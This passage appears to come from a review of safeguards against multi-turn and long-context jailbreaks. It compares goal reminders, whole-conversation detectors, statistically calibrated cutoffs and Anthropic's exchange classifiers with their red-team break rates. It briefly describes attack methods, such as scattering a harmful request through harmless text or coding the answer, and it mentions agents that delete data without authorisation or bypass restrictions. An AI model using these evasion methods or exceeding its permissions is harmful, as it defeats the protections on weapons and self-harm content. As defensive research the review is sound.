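Researchers have tested reminders in other settings. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, had small open models play customers with a goal, such as changing a flight, over roughly ten turns. They measured drift as the difference between a model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1, which had the original goal in front of it. They then fitted a simple equation to the change from one turn to the next:

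change in drift = a + b·D

Here D is the current drift. If b is negative, drift tends to rise when it is low and fall when it is high, so it settles around −a/b. With a = 4 and b = −0.2, for example, it would settle around 20. Drift did level off in these tests, and restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered the level. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimated level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 and the measured drift fell by up to 30%, though in some cases it rose again after the reminder. The tests ran for only ten turns, which is too few to show that drift would stay level for several hundred.

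Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, used newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages in which a model played a student with ADHD. Four models repeatedly rated how strongly the student showed each of 18 symptoms, without seeing the instructions. The researchers compared three kinds of reminder with no reminder at all:

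| Reminder | Reduction in drift |
|---|---|
| A fixed two-sentence reminder of the role | 22–27% |
| The full role description again | 35–38% |
| A new instruction naming the behaviour to correct | 87% |

Waiting for signs of drift before sending a reminder worked no better than sending one on a fixed schedule, so monitoring seems more useful for deciding what a reminder should contain than when to send it. However, the input to the model that wrote the tailored instructions included which ratings had changed, and the researchers used the same ratings to score the result, which may have made the 87% higher than it would be on an independent measure. Tailoring also requires extra models to rate the conversation and write the instructions, which takes more computation than repeating a fixed text.

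These results are only indirect evidence about safeguards, because nobody in either experiment was trying to make the model misbehave. A model that stops playing a distracted student may also be returning to its normal behaviour, whereas the safety problem is usually that a model departs from it. The experiment based on Summer Yue's inbox tested something closer to a real safeguard, and repeating a restriction prevented more than half of the unauthorised deletions.

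### Judging the whole conversation

Checking each message separately with a classifier takes little compute, but a gradual attack may contain no message that looks harmful. Checking more messages also creates more chances for a false alarm. If a classifier wrongly flags 2% of harmless messages and its errors are independent, a harmless conversation of 30 messages has a 45% chance of at least one false alarm.

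*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compared the two approaches with the same detector. When the detector saw only the current message, it wrongly flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6% of harmful ones. When it saw all the user's messages so far, it wrongly flagged 22% and missed 4%, and overall accuracy rose from 77% to 89%. The percentages fit a test of 224 conversations, 82 of them harmless, so the history prevented 24 false alarms but caught only three more attacks. The history mainly helped the detector recognise innocent messages, but the 22% false-alarm rate is still too high for any company to use it.

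Rereading the entire conversation after every message takes more computation as the conversation grows. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues at the security company Zscaler, 2026) describes a detector that avoids this by turning each message into a short numerical summary. A small model then looks for patterns across the summaries and returns to the details only where necessary. On 14,038 conversations, the detector scored 0.94 on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the alternatives, scored 0.07 lower and had twice the false-positive rate. Summarising each message separately might also reduce the dilution reported in *LongGuard*, though it could lose details that seem important only later.

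*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) adds a statistical guarantee. Its system updates a safety score after each exchange and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. To set the threshold, a developer collects malicious conversations and marks where each one first produces unsafe content. If the target is to stop 95% of attacks in time, the threshold must stop at least 96 out of 100 collected conversations in time, with the extra margin allowing for the small sample.

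The guarantee holds for any score, even a useless one, because a system could meet it by ending every conversation immediately. A better score lets more harmless conversations continue. The guarantee assumes that future attacks come from the same mix as the collected ones. Attackers can adapt within a conversation without breaking this assumption, but the 95% guarantee no longer applies if they study the finished system and invent a new approach.

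### Cost and robustness in production

The most extensive tests of whole-exchange classifiers come from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe two weaknesses in the company's earlier system, which classified inputs and outputs separately. Attackers could scatter parts of a harmful request through harmless text, or get the model to answer in coded terms that made sense only alongside the question. The first method resembles the inferred requests in Fu and colleagues' tests. A whole-exchange classifier reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it, which makes both attacks easier to spot.

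That first exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the old system. To reduce this, the researchers added a first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the second. In the production version, the first stage is a probe, a simple calculation on internal activity that the protected model has already produced. The probe adds almost no compute, and it passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

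The researchers paid people to attack each system with eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To count as a serious break, an attack had to get answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost | Serious breaks | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
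| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Production version with probe | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is much clearer than the gain in security. One serious break in 198,000 attempts could easily be luck, since the old system's rate would have produced only about four. The three newer systems together had eight in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, which is better evidence. But the systems protected different models, and the researchers changed some of the questions and payments between rounds.

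In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the production version, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight questions in that much detail. The paid attackers found no such method for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

These tests provide little evidence about very long contexts. When Cunningham and colleagues compared the probe with other classifiers, they cut the conversations off at 20,000 tokens, or 2% of a million-token window. The classifiers in *LongGuard* did badly on longer inputs. A classifier trained on weapons content would also probably miss a poor answer to someone who is suicidal.

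In its instructions on weapons, Anthropic also tells Claude Opus 5 to consider the conversation's "cumulative output" and to stop if the pieces add up to a weapons design or attack plan, even if a summary of an earlier session shows that Claude already helped. The instruction directly addresses models' tendency to stay consistent with what they have already done, but a long context may weaken it like any other instruction.

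False alarms disrupt users less when another model can take over. According to Anthropic's launch announcement for Fable 5, quoted in the same prompt, the model's safeguards would trigger in less than 5% of sessions and sometimes catch harmless requests. The user then gets an answer from Opus 5 instead of a refusal.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that does well against a fixed set of attacks can still fail against an attacker who studies it. The table shows which defences, including those from earlier sections, have faced attackers who could change their approach.

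| Defence | What it addresses | Main result | Main cost or gap | Tested against attackers who adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and turn limits | Many-shot prompts; drift | No failure rates published | Users lose long inputs or chats | No |
| Warning around the prompt | Many-shot prompts | Success fell from 61% to 2% | Effect on ordinary use unknown | No |
| Input classifier | Many-shot prompts | Stopped all plain attacks | Can miss disguised requests | Yes, an altered prompt got through |
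| Server-held or signed history | Invented earlier turns | Blocks them by design | No help with real turns or open models | No published test |
| Reminders | Drift; fading instructions | 22–38% less drift, or 87% if tailored | Can disrupt conversations | No |
| Whole-exchange classifiers | Harm spread over a conversation | One serious break in 198,000 attempts | Main tests cover only weapons | Yes |
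| Training on many-shot attacks | Many-shot prompts | At least 97% acceptable answers with 48 examples | May only delay longer attacks | No |
| System prompt | Poor answers in conversations | Self-harm score rose from 60% to 94% | May weaken in long chats | Partly, with simulated users |
| Drift correction | Movement away from normal behaviour | Nearly 60% fewer harmful answers | Needs access to the model's activations | No |
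| Safety summaries | Warning signs from earlier chats | Safe responses improved by 39% and 52% | Mistakes carry over to later chats | None reported |
| Trajectory monitoring | Agents that bypass restrictions | Caught "considerably more" bad actions in replays | May act too late | No |

Whole-exchange classifiers have the best evidence by this standard. *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain* (2024) tested an early version against human attackers, who made more than 3,000 attempts and found six that worked. Conf-Guard's developers also used an automated attacker that could respond to the model. Cisco's multi-turn attacks were adaptive too, but Cisco tested models without a product's filters, so its results mainly show how well safety training holds up alone.

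Anthropic's simulated users are a weaker test of the system prompt, because each follows a set plan and none searches for flaws in the prompt.

Even the best-tested safeguards mostly slow attackers down. Xander Davies's team at the UK AI Security Institute tests models from most of the leading developers, and he said in a talk that it had broken every model it tried (Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*). One model took about ten minutes to break, and another, released six months later, took more than seven hours. Davies attributes such gains mainly to deliberate investment in classifiers and training, and says that models have not become much harder to break just by becoming more capable. He calls attack time a rough measure, and it covers jailbreaks of all kinds, not only those that use a long context.

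Protection also varies by subject within the same model. Davies reports that in one case his team needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse but only about ten minutes to get help with other kinds of harm.
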